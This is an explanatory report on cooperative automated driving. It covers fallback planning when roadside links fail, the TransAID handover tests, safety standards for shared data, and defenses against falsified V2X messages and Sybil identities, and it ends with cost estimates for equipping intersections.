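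### What the vehicle can check for itself

A car can test part of a message against its own knowledge. It can reject an object that jumps 20 m between two messages, or a planned path that leaves the road. It can compare the roadside unit's list of detected objects with its own where their sensors cover the same area. It can also look for itself in the roadside list. If the roadside unit detects the car in the right place at the right time, the unit's clock, map and at least one of its sensors are probably working.

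None of these checks covers the area behind the building. A unit may report the car's position correctly and still miss a cyclist on the crossing road because another sensor has failed. The checks are good at detecting crude, system-wide errors but not a single missing object. They are also designed to catch accidental errors, and someone who falsifies messages can make those messages plausible.

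A backup path, like the one each car kept in Braunschweig, is useful only if the car can still follow it. The car from the first section approaches a blind corner at 40 km/h and needs 21 m to stop. It can brake as its backup until it is 21 m from the meeting point. After that it can no longer stop in time, and continuing may be safer.

The car then has to travel 25.5 m to get its whole length of 4.5 m past the meeting point, and this takes 2.3 s. Another vehicle at 50 km/h covers 32 m in that time. If the last report showed at least 32 m of empty road on each side, plus a little for the age of the message, the car can lose the link and still cross ahead of any vehicle that keeps to 50 km/h. If the roadside sensors cover only 20 m, the car has no such backup and should approach more slowly even while the link is working. It should also approach more slowly when a pedestrian is waiting at the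 kerb, since she is already close enough to step out.

### Handing over to a driver

A Level 3 car that can't continue can ask its driver to take over, but the driver needs time to understand the situation. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which drivers took about 10 s to steer steadily again when handovers came at regular intervals, and 35 to 40 s when the intervals varied. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 m in 10 s and about 600 m in 35 to 40 s.

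A handover therefore works for problems the system can foresee, such as roadworks, but not for a link that fails two seconds before an intersection. A Level 4 vehicle must always be able to reach a safe state by itself, through what engineers call a minimal risk maneuver. This may mean stopping in the lane, although a stopped car can block traffic or cause a crash.

### The TransAID tests

TransAID, an EU-funded project, studied how roadside infrastructure could support both handovers and safe stops. Coll-Perales and colleagues tested its methods with one Kia Niro on an airfield runway at Griesheim, Germany. The car drove at 60 km/h toward a section closed to automated driving. In all 50 runs, the researchers assumed the driver did not respond. After 10 s, the car had to slow to 20 km/h and find a parking space on an emergency lane, where the researchers had designated some stretches as free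 and others as occupied.

In some runs, the roadside unit broadcast only a general hazard warning, which gave the location where the closed section began. In others, it sent an extended maneuver coordination message (MCM) that specified when the car should alert the driver and where there was a free space.

| Information from the roadside | Search for a space at 20 km/h | Runs ending in a safe space |
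|---|---|---|
| Warning only | None | 12.5% |
| Warning only | Up to 50 m | 50% |
| Warning only | Up to the closed section | 62.5% |
| Individual advice | Not needed | 100% |

The warning took effect 500 m before the closed section. The car travelled 166 m while it waited for the driver and another 150 m while it slowed down, so it passed every space in the first 316 m. Searching longer for a space helped, but when the longest search failed, the car stopped in the driving lane only 2 m before the closed section. With individual advice, the roadside unit could choose a space and then time the handover to suit it.

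The test setup favoured individual advice. At least one space was always free, the researchers gave the roadside unit the list of free spaces so it didn't have to detect them, and the car didn't have to react to other traffic. The percentages for the warning match one, four and five of the eight layouts tested, so they depend heavily on where the researchers put the spaces. In calculations covering every possible position of a single space, the warning led to a safe stop in only 5.5 to 33.5% of cases. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but it makes sense that there is one, because a car can plan a stop better if it knows where the space is.

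The tests also showed that the car should determine when to slow down. The roadside unit had no data on how quickly the car would slow down, so it allowed extra distance. When the car followed the advice to slow down immediately, it drove up to 280 m at 20 km/h before reaching its space, which takes about 50 s. When it used data on its own brakes, it kept its speed and slowed down just before the space.

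Another aim was to keep several cars from handing over at the same place. In earlier simulations that Coll-Perales and colleagues cite, spreading out the handovers made it 88% less likely that vehicles would come within three seconds of a collision. A similar problem could arise when a roadside unit breaks, because every car that depends on it may fall back at the same moment. The unit can't coordinate the cars after it has failed, but it could send each one a stopping place in advance, which the car could store for as long as the place was likely to stay free.

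The best place to stop also depends on the conditions. In *Decision Strategy for Stop Method in MRM based on Operational Design Domain*, Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues examine how the choice of stopping place and method changes with the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated system is meant to work). Stopping in the lane may be acceptable on a 30 km/h campus road but dangerous just after a bend on a faster road.

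### Has anyone cut the link on purpose?

TransAID tested a case in which the driver did not respond but the radio still worked. For cooperative driving, a more informative test removes messages while a vehicle is relying on them. The clearest examples from 2025 and 2026 are simulations. *LAST-V2X* removed the relayed warning, and Wang and colleagues dropped up to 80% of their server's messages. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) added delays and position errors to cooperative perception on 32 test routes and reported potential weaknesses in several key components.

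There is less evidence from the road. Mizdrak and colleagues did not cut the link in Braunschweig, and although the cars switched smoothly between roadside and onboard planning, these switches were planned and happened at known places. Suddenly losing the link in the middle of a turn would test whether the backup path is ready, whether the car switches to it in time, and whether the cars around it can cope with the change.

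### One operating domain for two systems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It normally starts from the operational design domain. When a car relies on roadside sensors, that domain has to cover both the car and the sensors.

Suppose the bus's sensors work in rain of up to 20 mm an hour and the roadside lidar in rain of up to 10 mm. The bus can use its higher turning speed only up to 10 mm, where both work. Between 10 and 20 mm it can still turn at 3 km/h, because that speed doesn't depend on the lidar. Above 20 mm it shouldn't drive. The joint system's domain for the faster turn therefore lies inside its domain for the slower one, and the bus has to determine at every moment which domain it is in.

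Horisawa, Shimono and colleagues (2025), in *Framework study for cooperative system to define ODDs for cooperative automated driving*, set out a method for defining operational design domains and apply it to a case. They argue that designers need to establish how the various functions affect one another, and how much the performance of each one varies, before deciding what cooperative system to build and where it may operate. In CooL4's early planning, METI's 2023 report sorts possible systems by how much the vehicle and the roadside each do, and assumes for this purpose that messages are never late or lost. That assumption is reasonable for listing the options, but it is a poor basis for setting a speed because real messages can be late or lost.

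5GAA proposes that the sender check whether the conditions of its own domain hold and send a message whenever this changes. The sender is best placed to check, since fog may surround a roadside unit while the approaching car is still in clear air. But the two sides must define their conditions in the same way. If one manufacturer's "light rain" is another's "heavy rain", the car may rely on data that the sender's manufacturer never meant for that use.

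### What the safety standards leave open

Two international standards address different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a lidar that loses power. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a lidar that has no fault but misses a pedestrian in heavy rain. Shared information can go wrong in both ways, so a cooperative system needs to be analysed under both standards.

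Under ISO 26262, engineers first define the "item", the system they are analysing, and list the ways it could malfunction in different situations. For each combination of malfunction and situation, they judge how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could avoid the harm. These judgements determine a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest.

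In a cooperative system, the item (the system under safety analysis) extends beyond the vehicle. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) includes the network, roadside sensors and parts of other vehicles, and offers a simplified analysis for a first estimate of the required safety level. It also stresses that this level depends on how the vehicle uses the information. A message about a stopped car needs less protection if it lights a symbol on the dashboard than if it triggers emergency braking. A roadside operator therefore can't determine the required level without knowing how the receiving cars will use the message.

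This kind of analysis is feasible when one team can describe the whole system. Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners' *Traffic Optimization for Signalized Corridors* (2020) applied the early steps of ISO 26262 to a system in which vehicles respond to traffic signals. The analysis is harder when a carmaker sells vehicles that will encounter roadside units from dozens of suppliers, some of which don't exist yet.

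ISO 21448 offers a partial model. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains how a supplier can develop a component separately, based on assumptions about the vehicle and about how often the component may perform inadequately. The carmaker later confirms these assumptions for the complete vehicle. A supplier of roadside units could state that its unit misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000 under specified conditions, and a carmaker could design for that figure.

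The analogy weakens after installation. A carmaker can confirm a supplier's assumptions once, before selling the car, and control later changes. But another organization maintains the roadside unit, and trees grow and road layouts change around it. Someone has to keep confirming the figure for each site, and the cars need a warning when it no longer holds. *S2V2X* proposes treating V2X as one more perception sensor with its own safety targets. That makes the targets explicit, but unlike a sensor built into the car, V2X differs from one junction to the next.

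5GAA suggests that approval authorities could certify a sender's slow-changing properties. The sender would then transmit its certificate along with live data on its condition. This would spare the receiver a mass of technical detail, some of which the sender would want to withhold to protect privacy or trade secrets or to limit liability. Carmakers, road operators and authorities would also have to agree on who issues certificates and what they mean. 5GAA wants responsibility for an action to stay as close as possible to the party that performs it, usually the car.

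*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites newer documents on related problems: ISO/TS 5083:2025 on the design and testing of automated driving systems, ISO/PAS 8800:2024 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and ISO 34503:2023 on specifying operational design domains. In 2025, 5GAA still saw a clear need for standards specifically for shared data. It named the groups behind ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and an ETSI working group as candidates to develop them.

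### Real cars in simulated traffic

Collecting evidence for a safety case on the road is slow. To show with 95% confidence that a roadside unit misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 pedestrians in a row without a miss. To show directly that the car and the roadside unit together miss fewer than one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000. Measuring each system's miss rate separately and multiplying the two takes far fewer observations, but it assumes that the systems fail independently, and heavy rain can make both miss the same pedestrian. Testers therefore have to examine both systems in the same bad conditions.

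Mixed testing connects real vehicles to simulated traffic, as in the campus trial in Tokyo. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform in Greece where real vehicles send CAMs and CPMs every 100 ms to a digital twin of the test track. Software combines the messages into a grid whose cells are marked occupied, free or uncertain. In a demonstration, three real vehicles drove through a double T-junction, and the researchers could add a virtual one.

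They then measured performance under normal conditions, in rain and at night, entirely in simulation. A single vehicle covered about a quarter of the area of interest, while six covered most of it. Cooperation helped most at night, when a single vehicle's detection was worst. But as they increased the position errors to 2 m, cooperation lost most of its advantage in detecting occupied cells, whatever the weather.

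Coverage hardly changed as the position errors grew. A car that checks only whether sensors cover an area would not detect the problem, even though the objects there were in the wrong places. In a safety case, position errors deserve as much attention as rain, at least if the simulated rain was realistic.

The platform can't yet be used to answer that question, because its developers haven't measured how closely the simulation matches reality. According to Bolovinou and colleagues, UN regulations on emergency braking, automated lane keeping and driver assistance allow virtual test results only if physical tests at the same facility validate them. All three regulations cover functions of a single vehicle, so testing a cooperative intersection would also mean deciding which roadside equipment to include.

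Another weakness is that the simulation sometimes slows down briefly, which changes when real messages arrive relative to simulated events, so two runs with the same starting conditions can turn out differently. This matters little when testing coverage, but in a test of late messages it would be hard to tell whether the car or the simulator had caused a failure. The developers plan to run all the components on a common clock.

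*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes another mixed platform, which covers all four classes of cooperation, from sharing status to exchanging control commands. On such a platform with reliable timing, testers could cut the radio link at every point of a real car's approach while a virtual cyclist emerges from behind a virtual building. They could find the last point at which the car's backup still works and compare it with the 21 m that the stopping-distance formula predicts.

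## How can a vehicle tell whether a message is honest?

A faulty sensor makes errors at random, but someone who controls a connected vehicle's software can choose which errors to send and when, such as reporting a van that does not exist or leaving a real cyclist out of an object list. Cryptography lets the receiving car check that the sender is entitled to take part, but the car needs other methods to judge whether the message is true.

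### What a signature proves

Each sender has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key. To sign a message, the sender's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes. It then combines the hash with the private key. The receiver uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. A certificate signed by an authority confirms that the public key belongs to an enrolled device. *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (Chen, 2026) finds that the American, European and Chinese systems now use compatible certificate formats.

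A valid signature proves that an enrolled device sent the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. Someone who controls a vehicle can alter the data before the software signs it, as *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) explains.

Roadside equipment has the same weakness, since a traffic signal could broadcast the wrong lane layout with a valid signature. Utah DOT's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified CIs* (2026) describes a project that aims to let carmakers trust that broadcasts from intersections are accurate, consistent and reliable as well as secure.

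### Two kinds of certificate

If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with a few radio receivers could follow it around a city. Europe and the United States therefore use two kinds of certificate. A long-term enrolment certificate identifies the device to the authorities. The car signs everyday messages with short-lived certificates that contain no identifying information, and it changes them often. Americans call these pseudonym certificates, and Europeans call them authorization tickets.

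Chen describes how a car obtains these certificates. In the United States, the car sends a request to a registration authority, which checks that the car is enrolled. That authority derives a new public key from the one in the request and forwards it to a second authority, which issues the certificate. In Europe, the car applies to an authorization authority, which asks a separate enrolment authority to confirm that the car is enrolled. Both systems divide the work so that no single authority should be able to connect a car's identity with the messages it sends.

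Receivers also need to know which authorities to trust. Europe keeps a central trust list for this, according to ISO/TC 204's *EU CCMS Security Policy*. The European Commission publishes the list on a website it describes as still being piloted.

### Withdrawing a certificate

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American design, which includes misbehavior reporting and revocation. A simple revocation list would have to name every unused certificate of every excluded vehicle, so 10,000 vehicles with 1,000 certificates left each would require ten million entries. The American design needs only one secret value per vehicle, which receivers can use to calculate the codes in all of that vehicle's remaining certificates.

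Europe relies more on expiry. Once the authorities withdraw a car's enrolment, it gets no new certificates, but it can keep using those it already has. A car that has stored a month's supply could send valid messages for up to a month. *CATS* (2025) describes a compromise in which stored certificates work only with a short activation code that the vehicle must keep renewing. An excluded vehicle no longer receives the code.

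All these methods start after someone has noticed and reported the misuse. A car approaching a junction has only seconds, so it has to judge the message itself.

### False objects and hidden ones

Hiding a real object is usually more dangerous than inventing a false one. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic that it could not fully see. When an oncoming vehicle was persistently missing from the car's data, the two collided.

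UC ITS's *Enhanced Perception with Cooperation between Connected Automated Vehicles and Smart Infrastructure* describes a University of California project that ran from September 2022 to June 2023 and aimed to understand problems such as delays, sensor faults and cyberattacks. In the project's final report, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe collecting lidar data at a real smart intersection on the UCLA campus. They also evaluated several scenarios in which a compromised onboard unit sent false data by V2X. They did this to understand the risks, and detection rates come from other studies that tested particular defenses.

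Objects that a dishonest sender hides are often harder to detect than ones it invents. Honest sensors routinely miss objects, so a single omission looks like an ordinary error. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025) note in *From Threat to Trust* that earlier defenses could detect false objects, but hidden ones remained a serious threat.

### What physics can rule out

*Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025) describes four levels of checks that other researchers had proposed. The examples here show how each level could expose a false van.

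| What the car checks | What would expose the van |
|---|---|
| The message itself | A speed of 900 km/h, or the same van listed twice |
| Movement over time | A jump of 20 m between two messages |
| Reports from different senders | The van overlaps another vehicle |
| The car's own sensors | The van stands where the car detects empty road |

The first two checks catch careless falsification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses a common set of test messages that includes fixed positions, random positions, positions with a constant offset, random speeds and delayed messages. If a car reports a speed of 40 km/h but a fixed position, the two conflict by the second message. Adding 5 m to every position creates no such conflict because the reported movement remains smooth, so the receiver needs an independent measurement of the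 car's position to detect the offset.

### Comparing views of empty road

Vehicles can provide such measurements by sharing which areas they observe to be empty. In the defense that Zhang and colleagues tested, each vehicle sends a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied, then checks the detected objects against the combined map. The method detected 91.5% of attacks, with a false alarm rate below 3%, in simulated traffic and a small set of recordings from real vehicles. It works only in areas that at least one honest vehicle observes.

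Redmill and Srinivasan used free space to update a trust score for each sender. In their simulation, a car turns left at a T-junction while a compromised vehicle reports a van that does not exist. An honest vehicle reports part of the same area as free. The car trusts its own sensors completely and gives every other sender an initial score of t = 0.7. The score then changes as follows:

- After a contradiction, t becomes αt + (1 − α)pt.
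- After a consistent report, t becomes αt + (1 − α) × min(t/p, 0.9).

Here p is a number below 1 that sets the size of the penalty, and α determines how much of the old score remains. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, for example, each contradiction multiplies the score by 0.9. Four in a row reduce it from 0.7 to 0.46, below the threshold of 0.5 at which the car stops using the sender's data.

In the simulation, the car detected the first contradiction after 6.3 s and excluded the sender at about 7 s. This gap of about 0.7 s is short enough to be useful, since a car at 40 km/h travels about 8 m in that time.

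However, a sender can regain its score easily. With the same values, a consistent report multiplies any score up to 0.72 by 1.125, which more than cancels one contradiction. A sender can therefore keep its score if the car detects only half of its false reports. In a similar case, with the threshold lowered to 0.3, another vehicle briefly blocked the honest vehicle's view, and the dishonest sender's score rose until the contradictions resumed.

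### One lie among many true reports

A sender that hides one object can also keep a high trust score by reporting the others correctly. Suppose it correctly reports 20 objects and hides the same one in each of ten successive messages. A simple Bayesian trust score is (1 + correct reports) / (2 + all reports). If the receiver counts all objects together, the score is 201/212, or 0.95. If it keeps a separate score for the hidden object, that score is 1/12, or 0.08.

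SABER, a method proposed by Liu and colleagues, is based on this idea. It keeps a general score for each sender and checks for objects that the sender repeatedly omits or that no other sender confirms. It then scores each suspicious object separately, and the lowest of these scores limits the sender's overall trust. SABER uses only the other senders' reports to judge whether an object exists.

Liu and colleagues compared SABER with MATE, which Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) present in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*. MATE estimates what each sender should be able to see, so that it does not penalize a vehicle for missing something behind a truck. In Hallyburton and Pajic's own simulations, it identified compromised senders with nearly 90% accuracy, even when two of the four senders were compromised. Liu and colleagues' comparison used simulated scenes with three to five connected vehicles,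 in which one sender falsified a single object for ten frames, or about a second.

| | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden object: dishonest senders flagged | 97% | 90% |
| Hidden object: honest senders flagged | 15% | 3% |
| False object: dishonest senders flagged | 11% | 100% |
| False object: honest senders flagged | 10% | 6% |

At this setting, MATE was hardly better than chance at identifying who had invented an object, partly because the sender's own reports made the object seem more real. SABER had the same problem when the researchers included a sender's own reports in its evidence, and its detection rate fell to 6% for hidden objects and zero for false ones. A different threshold would have recovered part of the loss.

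SABER needs time to collect evidence, so it may miss falsehoods that last only one or two frames. These brief falsehoods are less dangerous, because tracking software usually waits for an object to persist. More seriously, the tests exclude a sender that hides an object by falsely claiming that it cannot see the area.

Detection rates depend heavily on the kind of falsification. Wang, Muller and colleagues report that their defense, LUCIA, which gives less weight to learned features that disagree with the rest, succeeded against 94.93% of targeted attacks. When Liu and colleagues tested LUCIA, it flagged 91% of the senders that hid one object with the technique from the LUCIA paper. With another technique, it flagged 30% of dishonest senders and 28% of honest ones. The two papers measure success differently, but they share two authors, so unfamiliarity with LUCIA probably doesn't explain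 the gap.

Most of these methods trust the car's own sensors, which someone could deceive with a laser. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead compare each new picture with the last one that seemed reliable. They randomly split the senders into two groups and check the picture from each. If k senders are dishonest, a group has about a 1/2^k chance of containing none of them, so the share of groups that pass also indicates k. The method restored detection precision to 79–87% of its original level.

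Comparing each picture with the previous one is better at detecting large disruptions than a single missing cyclist. Honest pictures had a similarity of about 0.8 to the previous one, while falsified ones rarely exceeded 0.3. If one of 20 objects disappears and nothing else changes, the similarity is still 0.95. *GCP* (2025) looks for subtler changes by examining how objects have moved through the areas where detection is least certain.

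Even a low false alarm rate is a problem when dishonest senders are rare. Before the falsification began in the hidden-object tests, SABER flagged 1.5% of honest senders. If one sender in 10,000 is dishonest, SABER would flag about 150 honest senders for each dishonest one. That may be acceptable if the car only ignores flagged senders for a few seconds, but it is far too many if their certificates are revoked.

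A detection rate also doesn't show whether the car avoided a crash. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) points out that F2MD, an established test framework, evaluates detection and reporting instead of how vehicles move. A method that identified every dishonest sender one second too late to prevent a crash would still score well.

### Two senders disagree

Suppose a car approaches the blind corner at 40 km/h. The roadside unit reports that the crossing road is empty, while a taxi waiting on that road reports an approaching cyclist. The car's sensors can detect neither the taxi nor the cyclist.

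Redmill and Srinivasan's method would lower the taxi's score, because the taxi reports a cyclist where the roadside unit reports free space. This is correct if the taxi has invented the cyclist. But if someone has compromised the roadside unit, the car would distrust the honest taxi and ignore a real cyclist. The method is designed only for false objects, so the car should not use it to settle this dispute.

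Probability does not settle it either. Suppose there is a cyclist on the crossing road 10% of the time and each sender is right 99% of the time. The two possible explanations are:

- A cyclist is there and the roadside unit is wrong: 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.00099.
- No cyclist is there and the taxi is wrong: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00891.

The first accounts for 10% of the total, the same as the probability before either message arrived, so the two reports cancel out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also leave such a conflict unresolved when the two senders are equally trustworthy.

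The car can still act sensibly by treating the area as unknown and slowing to 29 km/h, as it would without messages. This delays it by about a second. Under this rule, a dishonest sender can delay the car by falsely reporting a cyclist, but it cannot hide a real one as long as an honest sender reports it. If only the roadside unit covers the area, no other sender can contradict it, and the car's safety at the higher speed depends on how well the operator protects the unit.

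### One party with many identities

Now suppose a delivery van also reports an empty road. If all three senders are independent, the probability of a cyclist falls from 10% to about 0.1%, and the car could reasonably keep its speed. But if the "van" is a second identity of whoever controls the roadside unit, its report adds no information and the probability is still 10%, about 90 times what the car calculated by assuming independence.

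In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. *Overview on Security Approaches in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2015) explains that an attacker can use this to influence votes among participants, although some protocols can withstand it up to a certain threshold. Pseudonyms make the attack easier, because a car with 20 certificates valid in the same week could pose as 20 vehicles and outvote 19 honest ones. These protocols protect the receiver only while the number of false identities stays below the threshold, and the receiver cannot tell how many there are.

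Authorities could issue each vehicle certificates that are valid only one at a time, though fixed changeover times would make successive certificates easier to link. Another solution ties each identity to a physical vehicle. *Detecting Sybil Attacks using Proofs of Work and Location in VANETs* (Baza, Nabil and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme in which roadside units confirm when a vehicle passes, and the sequence of confirmations becomes the vehicle's anonymous identity. False identities can be detected because those belonging to one vehicle have overlapping routes. Where roadside units are far apart, a computing puzzle limits how many routes one vehicle can create.

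At a junction with a trusted camera, a simpler check may be enough. The car could count a sender's report only if the camera detects a vehicle at the sender's stated position. This would stop one van from being counted as 20 senders, but it wouldn't stop several real vehicles under the same control from sending matching false reports. Hallyburton and Pajic likewise warn that coordinated senders could mislead MATE.

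### Exaggerated urgency

A driver or fleet operator may also misreport to save time, with no wish to cause harm. Perception checks are of little use here, because no sensor can measure how urgent a trip is. Several of the coordination rules described earlier reward such behavior:

| Rule | What a selfish vehicle gains from |
|---|---|
| The first vehicle to announce a merge gets the gap | Announcing merges it may not make |
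| The controller minimizes total delay | Overstating its delay or its number of passengers |
| Vehicles compare their cooperation costs | Overstating the cost of giving way |
| Vehicles reserve road space for a period | Reserving more space or time than it needs |
| Drivers without a radio go first | Switching off its radio |

One remedy is to base priority on facts that others can verify. Moveover's rule serves model cars in the order they reach a marked zone, so cars can exaggerate little if roadside sensors confirm their positions. A certificate can also state that its holder is an ambulance or a bus. A controller that takes reservations could release unused space early and lower the priority of vehicles that repeatedly fail to use the space they reserved.

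Researchers have proposed auctions and credits for cases where priority has to depend on private information. Under a well-known rule from economics, each vehicle pays for the delay it causes others. In the earlier example of a car and a van at an intersection, waiting would delay the car by 1.7 s or the van by 1.3 s, so a controller that minimizes total delay lets the car go first. If the van falsely reports a delay of 2 s, the controller lets the van go first instead.

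At one credit per second, the van would pay 1.7 credits for this, but going first is worth only 1.3 to it, so exaggerating would leave it 0.4 credits worse off. If both are honest, the car pays 1.3 credits and gains 1.7. Neither can do better by misreporting on its own, though two vehicles from the same fleet could still coordinate their claims.

If credits cost money, wealthier travelers could buy priority at every junction. A fixed allowance that nobody can buy or sell avoids this and lets people save credits for urgent trips. But the system then has to recognize each vehicle from one day to the next, and a vehicle with several accounts would receive several allowances.

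### Tracing misuse without tracking drivers

Changing certificates does not always prevent a car from being tracked. If a car at 50 km/h changes its certificate on an otherwise empty road, anyone listening can connect the old identity with the new one that appears 1.4 m further on in the next message. The car could stop transmitting for two seconds to prevent this, but it would travel 28 m without broadcasting its position. Changing certificates works better in dense traffic, where the new identity could belong to any of several cars. Sharing planned paths makes tracking easier, since a path also shows where the car is about to go.

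5GAA's *Privacy by Design Aspects of C-V2X* (2020) considers tracking by both outsiders and insiders, and concludes that some risks remain unresolved. Insiders can track a vehicle because revocation requires someone who can link its pseudonyms. If that ability is divided between organizations, they have to cooperate to identify a vehicle, which makes abuse harder but also slows investigations.

Trust scores pose the same dilemma on a smaller scale. A dishonest sender can escape a score tied to its pseudonym by changing its certificate and returning to the starting score of 0.7, but a score tied to the vehicle only works if every receiver can recognize that vehicle. A reasonable compromise is for cars to ignore a suspicious pseudonym for a short time and send the evidence to an authority, which identifies the vehicle only after several independent reports.

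However, the authority has to know that the reports are independent. Otherwise, one person with 20 pseudonyms could get an honest driver excluded. To prevent this, the authority must be able to link the pseudonyms of the vehicles that report misuse as well as those of the vehicle they accuse.

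## Is the roadside equipment worth building?

A roadside unit that cars can rely on needs sensors, a radio, electricity, a network connection and staff to maintain it for years. The return depends heavily on how many passing vehicles can receive its messages.

### The adoption arithmetic

If 20% of vehicles are connected, the chance that two vehicles approaching the same corner can exchange messages is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A roadside unit can serve all the connected vehicles at an intersection, which are 20% of the traffic, and its sensors also detect the other 80%. Often only one of two vehicles has to react to avoid a crash, and the chance that at least one is connected is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

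| Share of vehicles connected | Both of two vehicles connected | At least one of two connected | One particular vehicle connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 96% | 80% |

The last column applies when only one party can prevent the crash, as when a car turns toward a pedestrian. Direct messages between vehicles work only if both vehicles are equipped. A roadside unit with sensors needs only one of them to be equipped or, in the last column's case, the vehicle that can prevent the crash. Its advantage is therefore largest when few vehicles are equipped. When 20% are equipped, it covers nine times as many encounters between vehicles as direct messages do, but at 80% it covers only one and a half times as many.

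Connected cars can partly replace the roadside sensors by reporting what they detect. If 20% of vehicles are connected and five others are near the corner, the chance that at least one of those five is connected is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But that vehicle also has to be where its sensors can detect the hidden cyclist.

All these percentages apply to intersections with roadside equipment, which most intersections lack, whereas a car's radio works wherever it meets another equipped car. Across a country, roadside sensors cover more dangerous encounters than direct messages only if over 11% of those encounters happen at equipped intersections, because 36% of 11% is about 4%, the share that direct messages cover. A city that starts with its most dangerous intersections could reach that threshold by equipping far fewer than 11% of its intersections.

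### What an equipped intersection costs

Published American prices differ by a factor of twenty, mainly because some cover only a radio and others a complete system. The US transport department's summary *Connected Vehicle Survey Study from 39 State DOTs Revealed Annual Roadside Units* (2024) lists Georgia's roadside radios at $4,150 each, of which $1,300 is for the device and the rest for installation and configuration. Minnesota spent $1 million on 22 intersections, or about $45,000 each.

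USDOT's *Total System Cost for Maryland's Dual Mode DSRC/C-V2X* (2023) describes a site with cameras that detect pedestrians. The site cost $84,000, including a year's maintenance. The supplier received $50,000, and the other $34,000 paid for design, reviews, project management and the state's share of the installation. Later sites could be cheaper if engineers reuse the design.

Roadside equipment also costs money to run. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs are Estimated at $3,000 to $5,000* (2025) lists Tennessee's estimates for security certificates and management software.

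| Item | Published cost |
|---|---|
| Roadside radio, installed and configured | $4,150 |
| Network connection | $3,000 if a suitable line exists, up to $40,000 if not |
| Complete site with cameras | $84,000, including the first year's maintenance |
| Maintenance of the radio | $1,800–3,500 a year |
| Security certificates | $360–480 a year |
| Management software | $600–2,400 a year |

None of these sources lists the costs of electricity or sensor recalibration separately. A roadside radio alone can broadcast traffic signal timing but cannot detect a cyclist, so a budget based on $4,150 per intersection does not pay for the wider coverage calculated above.

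### One intersection over ten years

These costs can be compared with the value of preventing a crash. USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), the national V2X plan, cites a 2017 estimate for two applications that use messages between vehicles to warn drivers at intersections and during left turns. With full adoption, they could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes a year and save $55 billion to $74 billion, or roughly $125,000 per crash.

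Suppose that a city builds a site like Maryland's, under these assumptions:

- It costs $84,000 in the first year and $10,000 in each of the next nine. Published charges account for up to about $6,400 of the $10,000, and the rest is an allowance for electricity, data and recalibration.
- Replacing worn-out equipment once costs another $26,000.
- The intersection has one crash a year that a warning to one particular vehicle could prevent.
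- 20% of vehicles are connected, and the warning works in 80% of cases.

The total cost is $200,000. The equipment prevents 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 crashes a year, or 1.6 in ten years, and preventing them is also worth $200,000. The project just breaks even before later benefits are discounted.

With the other assumptions unchanged, the benefit over ten years is $1 million multiplied by the number of preventable crashes a year and by the share of connected vehicles:

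| Preventable crashes a year | 5% connected | 20% connected | 50% connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.2 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The choice of site therefore matters as much as adoption. One preventable crash a year is plausible at a busy intersection but probably too high for a typical one. The United States has over 350,000 traffic signals, according to *The Need for Speed* (Chace, 2026), US Senate testimony by the head of the trade association ITS America. Even if every crash in the 2017 estimate happened at a signal, each signal would average 1.3 to 1.8 crashes a year, and many of those crashes happen at intersections without signals.

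The example also leaves out the equipment in the vehicles, which Tennessee puts at $2,000 to $3,000 each. In a city with 100,000 vehicles and 200 equipped intersections, fitting 20% of the vehicles would cost at least $40 million, compared with $17 million to build the sites. Radios fitted at the factory should be cheaper, and they are useful elsewhere too, but an evaluation that leaves out their cost overstates the project's net benefit.

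An automated vehicle that slows down enough for a blind corner is already safe there, so the roadside data mainly saves it about a second. If 5,000 vehicles a day pass the corner and 20% of them save a second each, the total is about 100 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that is worth $2,000, a tenth of the equipment's yearly cost. Even if every vehicle could use the data, the time saved would cover only half the cost.

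### China builds first

China has gone furthest in building this equipment, under a policy called "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Xinhua's *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点* (2026) cites industry ministry figures, released in July, showing that twenty pilot cities had installed over 60,000 devices, which had served over 100,000 vehicles. That is fewer than two vehicles per device, although one intersection may have several devices.

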